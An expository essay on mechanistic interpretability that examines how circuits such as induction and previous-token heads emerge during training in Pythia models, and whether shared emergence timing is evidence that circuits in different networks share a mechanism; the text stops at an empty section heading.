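# Circuit identity across neural networks: what the timing of a circuit's emergence in training can show

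## What is a circuit, and how is its formation observed?

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by analysing the computations inside it. Much of this work describes circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network's computational graph, a few components and the connections between them, that accounts for the network's behaviour on a given task. Researchers usually find a circuit in one trained network and hope that the finding applies to others. Circuits that seem to do the same job often appear in different networks, but in different places and sometimes after different amounts of training. The problem of circuit identity is whether, and on what grounds, to count two such circuits as the same. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) describes this problem for large language models and proposes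 the timing of a circuit's appearance as one possible ground.

### Tokens, layers and attention heads

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It does this by giving every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. During training, the model predicts the tokens in a batch of text, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its computations) to lower the loss, a measure of how bad the predictions were. Each adjustment is called an update, or step.

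Inside the model, each token has a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector starts out representing the token alone and then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. In the notation of a recent survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, with the details of normalisation left out, layer $\ell$ turns the stream $h_{\ell-1}$ into $h_\ell$ in two moves:

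$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The first term is the sum of the outputs of the layer's attention heads, the only components that move information from earlier tokens to the current one. The second term, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. Because every component adds its output to the stream, a component in a late layer can use the output of one in an early layer.

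An attention head does two separable things. First, it computes a query from the current position and a key from every position up to and including the current one, and weights each position by how well its key matches the query. The weights are positive and sum to one. Second, it takes a value from each position in proportion to its weight, and adds the transformed result to the stream at the current position. When researchers write that a head "attends to" a token, they mean only that the weight on that token is large. The weights don't show what information the head takes from the token.

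### Testing a circuit

A model's computational graph has attention heads and MLPs as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a part of this graph. Its mechanism is the procedure it carries out, described without reference to particular components, so two models could use the same mechanism with different heads.

A standard task shows how the tests work. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, gave models the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", and the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" measures how well the model does. The simplest causal test is ablation: remove a component, for example by replacing its output with zeros, and see how far the measure falls. Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model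 on a corrupted sentence in which Mary gives the drink, records the activations of some component $S$, and inserts them into a run on the original sentence $x$. With $M$ as the measure, the effect of the component is

$$s_S(x) = M(\text{normal run}) - M(\text{run with } S \text{ overwritten})$$

If "Mary" leads "John" by 3 in the normal run and by 0.5 after the overwrite, the effect is 2.5, so the component evidently carried much of the information about who gave the drink.

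Both tests show whether the behaviour depends on the component. To test whether a proposed circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, researchers instead leave the circuit alone and overwrite everything outside it. If the model still answers "Mary", Tigges and colleagues call the circuit faithful. They searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance, considering only circuits with at most 5% of the model's edges.

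These tests rarely give clear results. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is seldom small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variation in behaviour. One reason is redundancy. If two heads do similar work, ablating one may change little, which hides its importance.

### The induction circuit

The induction circuit matters most for questions of timing, and it is also one of the simplest circuits. If a text has token A at position 7, token B at position 8, and A again at position 30, the token at position 31 is likely to be B. The induction circuit predicts this B using two attention heads in different layers.

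The first head is a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one. At position 8, it attends to position 7 and adds to the stream at position 8 the information that the preceding token was A. It does the same at every position, so the stream at each position contains information about which token came before.

The second is the induction head, in a later layer. At position 30, its query encodes "A". Its keys use the labels that the previous-token head wrote, so the query matches the key at position 8, where the preceding token was A. The head therefore attends to position 8, copies the identity of the token there, B, and raises B's logit.

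Neither step depends on what A and B are, so researchers can test for induction on random tokens, where memorised phrases cannot help. The first step must happen in an earlier layer than the second. In the first layer, the key at position 8 contains information about B but not A, because no head has yet moved information between positions. A standard single-layer model therefore cannot build the circuit.

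*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by behaviour alone. On a repeated random sequence, the head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). The definition does not mention a previous-token head, and there is at least one other way to satisfy it. The paper reports evidence of a different arrangement in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, where an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and retrieves its *position*, which the induction head then shifts forward by one. This head still meets the behavioural definition, although it works by a different procedure.

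The previous-token version has causal support in small models. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, in a comment published with the paper, described replacing each head's computed attention in a two-layer model with an idealised pattern. Exact attention to the preceding token recovered 99% of the loss difference caused by ablating the previous-token head. For the induction head, attending to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%, and matching on two preceding tokens added another 10%.

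The choice of ablation matters here too. Olsson and colleagues mostly zeroed a head's output while keeping all later attention patterns fixed. A previous-token head contributes to this circuit by changing a later head's attention pattern, so this method misses that contribution. Detecting it requires an ablation that lets later patterns change.

### Seeds, checkpoints and the Pythia suite

To watch a circuit form, a researcher needs checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training. Comparing formation across models also requires models that differ in known ways. A model instance is one trained network, fixed by its architecture, initial weights and training data. The seed is the number that determines a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in seed are about as alike as two separately trained networks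 can be.

The research group EleutherAI built a family of models for this kind of work. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (weights). The number of heads ranges from 48 in the smallest model (6 layers of 8) to 1,440 in the largest (36 layers of 40). The group trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a version with near-duplicates removed. Within each set, every model saw the same data in the same order. Training ran for 143,000 updates of 2,097,152 tokens each (1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens), or about 300 billion tokens in total.

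Each model has 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps that double from 1 to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps. The suite has since grown. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of attention heads and ambiguous words, used a version with 14 million parameters. Trott used nine released seeds for each of four sizes: 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters.

Every Pythia model trains on the same number of tokens per update, so events occur in the same order whether progress is counted in updates or in tokens. Between suites, the two measures can give different orders because the number of tokens per update depends on batch size and context size.

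The suite is useful here because of its early checkpoints. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found no other available family with checkpoints early enough to show induction heads forming. The OLMo models, for instance, have a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and the first comes after 4 billion tokens of training.

### Scoring the heads

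With checkpoints in hand, the researcher runs one measurement on each of them. Two scores do most of the work, and both are averages of attention weights. Write $A_h(i,j)$ for the weight that head $h$ places on position $j$ when the current position is $i$. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, Trott's score for attention to the preceding token is

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1)$$

The sum starts at 2 because the first token has no predecessor. For induction heads the usual measure is the prefix-matching score. Take a random sequence of $L$ tokens and repeat it once, so that the text has $2L$ tokens. In the second copy, the earlier occurrence of the token at position $i$ is at $i-L$, and the token that followed it is at $i-L+1$. The score, in the form Aoyama and colleagues use (with $L$ normally 50), is the average weight on that spot:

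$$P_h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=L+1}^{2L} A_h(i,\,i-L+1)$$

Here is an invented example of one head's attention on the sequence A B C A B C, where $L=3$. Each row shows where the head attends from one position.

| Current token | A (1) | B (2) | C (3) | A (4) | B (5) | C (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1) | 1.0 | | | | | |
| B (2) | 0.7 | 0.3 | | | | |
| C (3) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | | | |
| A (4) | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | | |
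| B (5) | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | |
| C (6) | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The prefix-matching score uses only the second copy. Position 4 should attend to position 2, position 5 to position 3, and position 6 to position 4. Those weights are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, so the score is 2.1/3 = 0.70. The score for attention to the preceding token uses the entries just left of the diagonal: 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Their mean is 1.2/5 = 0.24.

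A head that spread its attention evenly over all available positions would score 0.29 on so short a text, since position 2 can attend to only two positions. The score of 0.24 is therefore not evidence of even a weak previous-token head. The baseline for uniform attention shrinks as the text grows. For prefix matching with $L=50$ it is about 0.014, so a score of 0.7 there is strong evidence of prefix matching.

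### Onset, slope and peak

Scoring a circuit at every checkpoint gives its developmental trajectory, the curve of its measured strength over training. The circuit's emergence time is the point at which that strength begins to rise sharply. Trott takes the highest score of any head in the model at each checkpoint and summarizes the resulting curve with three numbers. The peak is the curve's maximum. The slope comes from a straight-line fit of the score against the logarithm of the training step. The onset is the earliest step at which the rise in score, divided by the rise in log step, exceeds a threshold. Any single threshold would be arbitrary, so Trott averages the onsets for a range of thresholds from 0.01 to 0.3.

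Suppose the highest score is 0.20 at step 256, 0.22 at step 512 and 0.55 at step 1,000. A threshold of 0.01 detects the small rise between steps 256 and 512, while a threshold of 0.3 detects only the jump between steps 512 and 1,000. The averaged onset falls between the two, at a step with no checkpoint. Small differences in onset between models should therefore be interpreted with care.

Aoyama and colleagues define the emergence point and slope differently from Trott. They fit the curve with joined straight segments, take the first joint as the emergence point, and measure the slope of the next segment. Their slope describes only the rise, while Trott's describes the whole curve, including the flat stretches. The choice of behaviour also affects the measured timing. Aoyama and colleagues found that the model's accuracy at completing repeated sequences improved slightly later than its heads'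 scores. Accuracy improves only once the right token ranks first, and the model can change a great deal before then.

Because the curve takes the maximum over heads, it may not show one head weakening while another takes over its pattern.

### What an attention score leaves open

Each score covers only half of what a head does. A head can attend to the right token but have the wrong effect on the output. In their models of more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that scored well on prefix matching but lowered the logit of the token they attended to. These heads would count as induction heads by prefix matching alone, although they are nearly the opposite of what the full definition describes. The balance between the two scores also varies among heads that pass both tests. In a 40-layer model, one head that copied text literally scored 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89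 on copying, while another, which helped with translation, scored 0.85 and 0.20.

Logit attribution is a partial remedy. It converts a head's output directly into its effect on the logits, which shows whether the expected token's logit rises. Aoyama and colleagues found that this measure correlated highly with prefix matching in their models, which is reassuring for small models trained on ordinary text. But it captures only a head's direct effect on the prediction and misses any effect through later layers, which is how a previous-token head contributes to induction. Trott acknowledges that for such heads, attention to the preceding token is necessary but not sufficient to establish the function. Ablation or patching is needed to test whether later components use the head's output.

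### The 2022 finding

Much of the interest in the timing of circuits comes from work by Olsson and colleagues, who followed 34 transformers through training, from one-layer models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, and scored the attention heads at each checkpoint. In every standard model with more than one layer, induction heads appeared abruptly and early, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training (1 to 3 billion in the small models). For the large models, this was perhaps 1 to 2% of the way through training.

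The models' use of context changed in the same window. The researchers measured how much the extra context helped by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. The loss on the 500th token was lower by less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss) before the window and by about 0.4 nats after it, and the difference then stayed there regardless of model size. The overall loss curve showed a visible bump. Individual predictions changed as the circuit would suggest, and some got worse. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

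An experiment on the architecture strengthened the causal case. The team altered some models so that each head could mix the preceding token's key into the current token's key. This built in the function that a previous-token head normally has to learn. With the change, one-layer models went through the transition, which they otherwise never did, and two-layer models went through it earlier. In small models without MLPs, ablating the induction heads removed almost all of the measured benefit from context.

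The evidence was weaker for large models because the team had only 14 or 15 checkpoints for each, compared with 200 for each small model, and no ablations at full scale. They acknowledged that a more general change, such as the model learning to combine heads across layers at all, might produce both the induction heads and the better use of context. Later research has also narrowed the claim. Barez and colleagues cite work in which a different type of head comes to dominate learning from a few examples in the prompt.

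The early window also appears in other models. Tigges and colleagues found that induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens in most Pythia models. But Pythia's checkpoints are too sparse to time the event precisely. A window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens corresponds to roughly steps 1,200 to 2,400, and the suite has only one checkpoint in that range, at step 2,000. The 2022 study could not measure how far the window would move with another seed, because it followed one training run per model and all the models trained on a given dataset saw the same text in the same order.

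## What would make circuits in two models the same, and does timing matter?

The smallest Pythia model has 14 million parameters and six layers of four attention heads each. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a researcher finding that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of this model track which adjectives go with which noun, then asks what would happen if someone trained the model again with a different seed. There is no reason to expect the same two heads to track adjectives in the new model, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

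It is arbitrary because a layer simply adds up the outputs of its heads:

$$\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \mathrm{head}_{\ell,k}(h)$$

Because a layer adds up its heads' outputs, swapping head 1 with head 3, weights included, doesn't change what the network computes. There are 24 ways to order four heads, so the whole six-layer model has $24^6$, or about 191 million, numberings that all describe the same network. But moving a head to another layer does change the computation, because a head can use only what earlier layers have added to the residual stream.

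To describe a single model, a researcher can identify a circuit by its indices alone, such as "layer 4, heads 1 and 2". But most interpretability research aims at general claims, as Trott argues, and a general claim has to identify circuits by something other than indices.

### Five kinds of correspondence

Neuroscientists have a similar difficulty, since no two brains are alike cell for cell. They compare cells by gene expression, connections, firing patterns and other properties. By analogy, Trott proposes five "axes of correspondence" between circuits in different models. The table gives an example claim for each axis, along with Trott's assessment of induction heads.

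| Axis | Example of a claim | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Every model in the sample has heads that perform function X | Models of many sizes have heads that meet the definition |
| Developmental | Heads that perform X emerge after 2 billion tokens in every model | Their trajectories are similar |
| Positional | Heads that perform X are halfway through the layers in every model | Their relative depth is similar |
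| Relational | Heads that perform X are in the layer just after heads that perform Y | They work together with previous-token heads |
| Configurational | The weights of heads that perform X lie in the same region of weight space | Trott knew of no test |

A circuit's position can be measured by layer number or by relative depth, and circuits in models with different numbers of layers can match on one measure but not the other. Layer 12 is the last layer of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model but the middle of the 410-million-parameter one.

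Induction heads do well on four of the five axes, and Trott considers them promising candidates for generalisation. On the relational axis, Trott treats their link to previous-token heads as true by definition, which is right if an induction circuit must include a previous-token head. But Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by behaviour alone, and in GPT-2 they found signs of an arrangement that works without a previous-token head. Under their definition, the link is an empirical finding that could fail to hold in other models.

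The axes also overlap. An induction head has to be in a later layer than the previous-token head it depends on, so a match in relations already restricts position. It also restricts timing, because the induction head can't work until the previous-token head does. Matches in relations, position and timing are therefore weaker evidence than three independent matches would be. Every claim in the table is also about "heads that perform X", so a researcher has to identify heads by function before comparing anything else about them.

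### Is timing part of what a circuit is?

There are two ways to understand the developmental axis. On the constitutive thesis, emergence time is part of a circuit's identity, so circuits that emerge at different times are to that extent different, even if they compute the same thing. On the evidential thesis, sameness depends only on what the circuits do and how they do it, and emergence time is fallible evidence of which mechanism is present.

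Trott does not separate the evidential thesis from the constitutive one. The paper's remark that matching trajectories might strengthen confidence in a circuit's identity fits the evidential thesis. Elsewhere, Trott writes that two circuits seem more similar if they also arise at similar points in training, which is closer to the constitutive thesis, at least as a matter of degree.

If someone copied the final weights of a trained model into a new one, the copy would give identical results on every ablation and patching test. But its circuits would have no developmental trajectory, so on the constitutive thesis they would not be the same circuits as the originals. That is hard to accept if the question is about mechanism. The thesis also makes sameness depend on how training time is measured. If two models differ in batch size, their circuits might emerge after the same number of tokens but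 different numbers of updates, and whether they were the same would depend on which unit was used. The milder idea that timing contributes to overall similarity is harmless, but it leaves open whether the mechanism is the same.

Biologists have argued over a similar question for a century. Structures in two species are homologous if both species inherited them from a common ancestor, as with the forelimbs of bats and humans. The traditional embryological criterion was that homologous structures develop in a similar way. Gavin de Beer, a British embryologist, collected cases where they don't. *Homology and Heterochrony* (Brigandt, 2006) takes the example of the vertebrate gut from de Beer's 1971 essay. The gut forms from the roof of the embryonic gut cavity in sharks, from the floor in lampreys, from both in amphibians, and from a different structure, the embryonic disc, in reptiles. De Beer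 concluded that comparative anatomy was the primary standard for homology. Developmental evidence still counted, but anatomy could overrule it.

Later work added genetics to the argument. In *Developmental system drift and flexibility in evolutionary trajectories*, True and Haag (2001) gave the name "developmental system drift" to cases where a trait stays the same while the processes that produce it diverge. For example, two roundworm species from different genera form the vulva from corresponding groups of cells, and neither forms one if the gene *lin-39* is defective. But the cells in the group that don't become part of the vulva fuse with the skin in one species and die in the other. Salamander digits form in the opposite order from those of other known four-limbed vertebrates, yet biologists still count them as homologous. McColgan and DiFrisco (2024) write in *Understanding developmental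 system drift* that homology generally survives changes in developmental timing, size, shape and function.

This supports the evidential thesis, but the comparison with neural networks is limited. Homology requires common ancestry, and two networks that start from separate random weights have no common ancestor. Two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model do have one, so the comparison suits them better. Separately trained networks are more like cases of convergence, where a similar trait evolves independently. McColgan and DiFrisco point out that it is unsurprising for convergent traits to have different genetic causes.

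Convergence sometimes reaches the same solution. True and Haag describe an experiment in which separate lines of a virus adapted for 1,000 generations to a new host and a higher temperature. One line had 14 single-letter changes and another had 13, and six of these were the same. In a fruit fly, similar pressures produced the same trend through different changes. European populations have longer wings at higher latitudes, and the same pattern appeared in North America within decades of the fly's arrival there. But the European flies have a longer wing vein near the body, while in the American flies the vein is longer farther out. Measuring only total wing length would miss this difference.

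The comparison also fails on function, since homologous structures can do entirely different things, whereas Trott treats a shared function as the one thing that matching circuits must have. The biological cases are good evidence that two structures can be the same even if they develop at different times, but they can't provide the standard for judging whether two circuits are the same.

### Is function enough?

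Trott considers the objection that circuits in two models are the same if they do the same job, which would make every axis other than function superfluous. Trott agrees that function is the minimal standard, and probably the only axis strictly necessary for asserting that two circuits implement the same function, but gives two reasons to consider the others. Agreement on timing or position can add confidence that the circuits are the same. And if circuits with the same function emerge at different times, that is itself informative, particularly when the gap can be linked to another difference between the models, such as size.

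The objection is that a shared function is sufficient for two circuits to be the same. Trott grants only that it is necessary, and only for concluding that the functions match, which is nearly circular. Trott also observes that different systems often perform the same computation in different ways. If so, a shared function can't be sufficient for a shared mechanism.

Much depends on what "function" covers. Circuits can be the same at one level of description and different at another, and at least three levels matter here:

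- *Input-output behaviour.* Both circuits produce the same predictions from the same text.
- *Algorithm.* Both reach those predictions by the same steps. This is the level at which two circuits share a mechanism.
- *Components.* The same steps happen in corresponding heads and layers.

Two models can complete repeated sequences equally well using different algorithms. One might rely on the labels that a previous-token head writes, and the other on the position-shifting arrangement that Olsson and colleagues suspected in GPT-2. Two models can also use the same algorithm with different components. Both might rely on previous-token labels, for example, but one has its heads in layers 3 and 4 and the other in layers 6 and 9.

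Trott suggests, as an example of a functional criterion, that knocking out each circuit should change each model's behaviour in a similar way. Both of the induction algorithms above could meet this criterion, since removing either would leave a model unable to complete repeated sequences, so meeting it does not establish a shared mechanism. A stricter functional test that checks each intermediate step might establish one. But such a test compares algorithms as well as behaviour, and matching at every step is close to what "same mechanism" means.

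Behaviour can give no information about mechanism. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed a small recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, and a simple chain without feedback. At a certain delay after the input, the two give each output with the same probability. An experimenter who only set inputs and read outputs at that delay could not tell the networks apart after any number of trials.

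The same researchers also looked for circuits in trained models, using indirect-object identification, a task in which a model has to work out, for example, whether John or Mary receives the drink. They replaced the activations of a set of attention heads with those from a different prompt and counted how often the model's answer switched to match that prompt. They defined the circuit's size as the smallest number of heads for which the answer switched more often than a chosen threshold. They tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads in GPT-2 Small and in five models with the same architecture. The models were 98.9 to 99.8% accurate, but at a threshold of 95%, models that differed only in seed had circuits of either two or three heads. In one model, the number went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed about the same.

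Circuits that differ in these ways may still implement the same mechanism. Two heads in one model could divide up a step that a single head performs in another. The measure also has a sharp threshold, so a small change in success rate can change the number of heads in the circuit. If the best pair of heads succeeds 95.1% of the time at one checkpoint and 94.9% at the next, the circuit grows from two heads to three without any important change in the computation. Still, the finding shows that equal accuracy across seeds is a poor reason to assume the circuits are the same.

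### Several circuits in one network

Asking whether the circuit in one model is the same as the circuit in another assumes that each model has a single circuit for the task. There is now considerable evidence against this.

The clearest evidence that a mechanistic explanation may not be unique comes from networks small enough to search exhaustively. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues trained small multilayer perceptrons on Boolean functions, which take true-or-false inputs and give a true-or-false output. They then enumerated every explanation that met the field's own criteria, using two approaches. They either found a part of the network that reproduced the behaviour and then interpreted it, or proposed an algorithm and then looked for a place in the network that matched it. A single network could contain several circuits that made no errors, one circuit could have several interpretations, and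 several algorithms could match the network's internal causes and effects. Méloux and colleagues argue that mechanistic explanations can therefore be non-identifiable, a term from statistics for a quantity whose value can't be determined even from perfect data.

A 2026 follow-up, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, varied the architecture and training of such networks to find out when equivalent circuits appear. Wider hidden layers led to significantly more of them. Methods that push a network towards using fewer connections were only weakly related to uniqueness, while task complexity was a strong predictor. On simpler tasks the networks collapsed to one causal pathway, though with more redundant circuits. This is mildly encouraging for induction, which is simple by the standards of language tasks and so may also have only one causal pathway,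 even if many circuits could describe it.

Language models show a similar pattern, with better evidence on whether the alternatives matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Its main task was close to a pure test of induction. The prompt contained five tokens, a target, ten distractors and then the same five tokens again, and the model had to predict the target. The five sets of tokens used differed only in how common the tokens were in the training data. An algorithm found each circuit by testing connections one at a time and discarding any whose removal changed the model's output by less than a set amount. Three runs on each set of tokens in each model produced 75 circuits.

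The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found with only one set of tokens also helped with the others, which is evidence against the usual inference that the models have separate mechanisms for rare and common words. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated runs with equally common tokens gave different circuits. The researchers attribute this to redundancy. When either of two connections will do, the algorithm can discard one, and slight differences in the input determine which.

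To check that their method could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules that ablations had shown to depend on different components. The circuits for the two rules differed in both structure and function. The main result is still limited because the method measured connections between whole components, so it would have missed any specialisation inside a component.

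The result implies that researchers should measure how much circuits differ between runs on each model before comparing circuits across models. If two runs of the same algorithm on the same model can return different circuits, a similar amount of difference between two models is not evidence that their mechanisms differ.

Redundancy may not explain every case. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes a search that penalised each new circuit for overlapping with earlier ones. It found several small circuits that reproduced the behaviour on the same language-model task but had little in common. Tests in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) showed that the alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable. The model's confidence also seems to matter. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports an exhaustive test of subsets of neurons in pretrained language models.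 Alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

Trott cites a well-known precedent from neuroscience. In 2004, Prinz and colleagues simulated about 20 million versions of a small circuit that produces a rhythm in crustaceans, varying connection strengths and neuron properties. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) recounts that about 2% of the versions, or some 400,000, met all fifteen criteria drawn from biological recordings. But each simulation covered only one condition, so the study couldn't show whether two circuits with the same rhythm would still match after a disturbance. Similarly, agreement on one set of prompts doesn't show that two language model circuits would match under other conditions.

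"The same mechanism" is less definite than it sounds. If one network supports several algorithms equally well, it may share one of them with a second network and another with a third. A claim that two circuits are the same should therefore state the level of description and the tests the circuits passed.

### How much evidence is a difference in timing?

Once a researcher has fixed the level of description, Trott's suggestion that shared timing adds confidence becomes a claim about evidence, and Bayes' rule applies. Let $S$ be the hypothesis that two circuits with the same function use the same mechanism, $D$ the hypothesis that they use different ones, and $g$ the gap between their emergence times. Then

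$$\frac{P(S \mid g)}{P(D \mid g)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(D)} \times \frac{P(g \mid S)}{P(g \mid D)}$$

The odds of "same mechanism" after seeing the gap equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the gap if the mechanisms are the same, divided by its probability if they are different. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

The numbers in this example are all invented. After some functional tests, a researcher thinks it 80% likely, or odds of 4 to 1, that two models use the same induction mechanism. The table shows four things the researcher might then learn about timing. The middle columns give the probability of each observation if the mechanisms are the same and if they are different.

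| Observation | If same | If different | Likelihood ratio | New odds | Probability of same mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 4 billion tokens, same training configuration | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.8 to 1 | 44% |
| Gap of 4 billion tokens, of which the configurations predict 3 billion | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.9 | 3.6 to 1 | 78% |
| Almost no gap, and different mechanisms would emerge at scattered times | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 | 24 to 1 | 96% |
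| Almost no gap, and different mechanisms would emerge at about the same time | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 4.8 to 1 | 83% |

The first two rows have the same gap of 4 billion tokens, but it affects the odds that the circuits are the same very differently. If the models have the same configuration, a shared mechanism would be unlikely to produce that gap, so the odds fall by a factor of five. If the difference in configuration should by itself delay one model's circuit by 3 billion tokens, a shared mechanism would produce most of the gap anyway. Only the remaining 1 billion tokens count against sameness, and the odds barely change. If the gap had matched the prediction exactly, the odds might have risen, because a different mechanism might not have responded to the configuration in the same way.

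This calculation depends on a real prediction, because any two models differ in many respects and it is easy to attribute the gap to one of those differences after the fact. The estimate of 3 billion tokens therefore has to come from other training runs, ideally ones in which researchers changed only the configuration.

It also changes the significance of Trott's second point. Trott considers a difference in timing informative when it can be linked to other differences between the models, and mentions that previous-token attention begins earlier in larger Pythia models. Such a link helps explain how models learn. But the better it explains a gap in timing, the less we can infer from the gap about whether the mechanisms differ, so the link supports identity mainly by removing a reason to doubt it.

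The last two rows concern Trott's first point, that shared timing adds confidence. How much it adds depends almost entirely on when a different mechanism would have emerged. Trott notes that several kinds of specialised circuit begin to form between about 2 and 10 billion tokens. If circuits with different functions emerge in that window, different mechanisms for the same function could easily emerge then too, since they would be learned from the same regularities in the same text. The real situation is therefore probably closer to the last row than to the third.

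The ​significance of two circuits emerging in the same window depends on the proportion of rival mechanisms that would also emerge then, which could be most of them. The window's length doesn't measure that proportion. In Pythia, the window from 2 to 10 billion tokens is less than 3% of training, but it covers about 14% of the distance from the first update to the last on the logarithmic scale that Trott uses for training steps. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that some general change, such as the model learning to combine heads across layers, might underlie the induction transition. If so, any circuit that needs two layers might begin to form at that point. The shared timing would then be evidence of a shared precondition, but little evidence about the mechanism.

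Timing is more useful when two mechanisms imply different trajectories for their parts. A circuit that uses previous-token labels can't work until a previous-token head does, whereas the position-shifting arrangement doesn't need such a head. If a model's prefix-matching score rose before any head attended strongly to the preceding token, that would be nearly impossible under the first mechanism but quite possible under the second. The likelihood ratio would therefore be far from 1, even if the whole circuit emerged at an ordinary time.

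Direct measurements of the computation can be stronger evidence still. He and colleagues constructed two networks whose inputs and outputs gave a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 over any number of trials. Recording just one internal unit gave a ratio of 20 after about 17 trials. The gain would probably be smaller in a trained language model, which has many redundant parts. But researchers can repeat an intervention on thousands of prompts, whereas a pair of models provides only one gap in emergence times for each circuit.

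To use a gap in timing as evidence, researchers need to estimate how likely it is if two circuits share a mechanism and how likely it is if they don't. The obvious source for the first estimate is a set of training runs that differ only in seed. This assumes that the runs share a mechanism, though they can differ in the number of heads they need for the same task. The second estimate requires pairs of circuits that other tests have already shown to have different mechanisms, along with checkpoints from early enough in training to date both circuits.

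## How closely do circuit trajectories agree across models?

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released, for each of five small Pythia model sizes, nine new training runs that differ only in seed. Trott compared the trajectories of previous-token attention in all 36 models at four of those sizes (14M, 70M, 160M and 410M parameters).

### Previous-token attention in 36 models

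Trott ran each model on the Natural Stories Corpus, ten English stories of about 1,000 words each, at 16 checkpoints. In all four sizes, the score of the highest-scoring head stayed low for the first few hundred steps, then climbed steeply near step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. To see how much the models had in common, Trott fitted one smooth curve to the scores of all 36 models, using only the logarithm of the training step as input. The curve accounted for 95% of the variance in the scores (R² = 0.95). The choice of text hardly mattered, since attention in the 14M models began to change near step 1,000 on every story.

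Trott also correlated each trajectory with every other. The mean correlation was 0.99 between models of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. The paper gives standard deviations of 0.04 for same-size pairs and 0.003 for different-size pairs, but these are probably swapped. In the paper's regression, the correlation rises by 0.03 for each tenfold increase in the size of either model, which alone would spread the different-size correlations over a range of about 0.05.

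The timing also varied systematically with size. Trott regressed the onset, slope and peak of each trajectory on the logarithm of the number of parameters:

| Measure | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | −0.18 | 0.05 |
| Slope | +0.01 | 0.003 |
| Peak | +0.07 | 0.01 |

Larger models therefore started earlier, rose faster and reached a higher maximum. The onset coefficient makes sense only if the onset is also expressed as a logarithm, since a shift of a fifth of a step would be meaningless. If so, going from 14M to 410M multiplies the onset by $(410/14)^{-0.18} \approx 0.54$, so the largest models start after a little over half as many steps as the smallest. This whole effect of size is about as large as the gap between the checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000, which are almost a factor of two apart.

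Some of the effect could also come from how Trott measures onset. The measure uses fixed thresholds, so a taller curve crosses them sooner even if it has the same shape and timing. Larger models have taller curves. They also have more heads (384 in the 410M model and 24 in the 14M), and the best of 384 will tend to score higher than the best of 24. Trott reports that the result held for other thresholds and other definitions of onset. Defining onset relative to each model's own peak, such as the step at which the score reaches half its maximum, would remove the problem of curve height.

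The position of the heads varied more. The strongest previous-token head was in layer 3 in some 14M models and layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers, and attention to the preceding token fell on average with depth. The results for position, unlike those for the trajectories, also changed when Trott scored each head by dividing its attention to the preceding token by its attention to the current one.

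Trott concludes that these heads are systematic in when they emerge but not in where. This contrast is hard to assess because layers and training steps have no common scale. The 14M models agree on position to within one layer out of six and on timing to within roughly a factor of two in training steps, and it isn't obvious which agreement is closer.

### What a high correlation can miss

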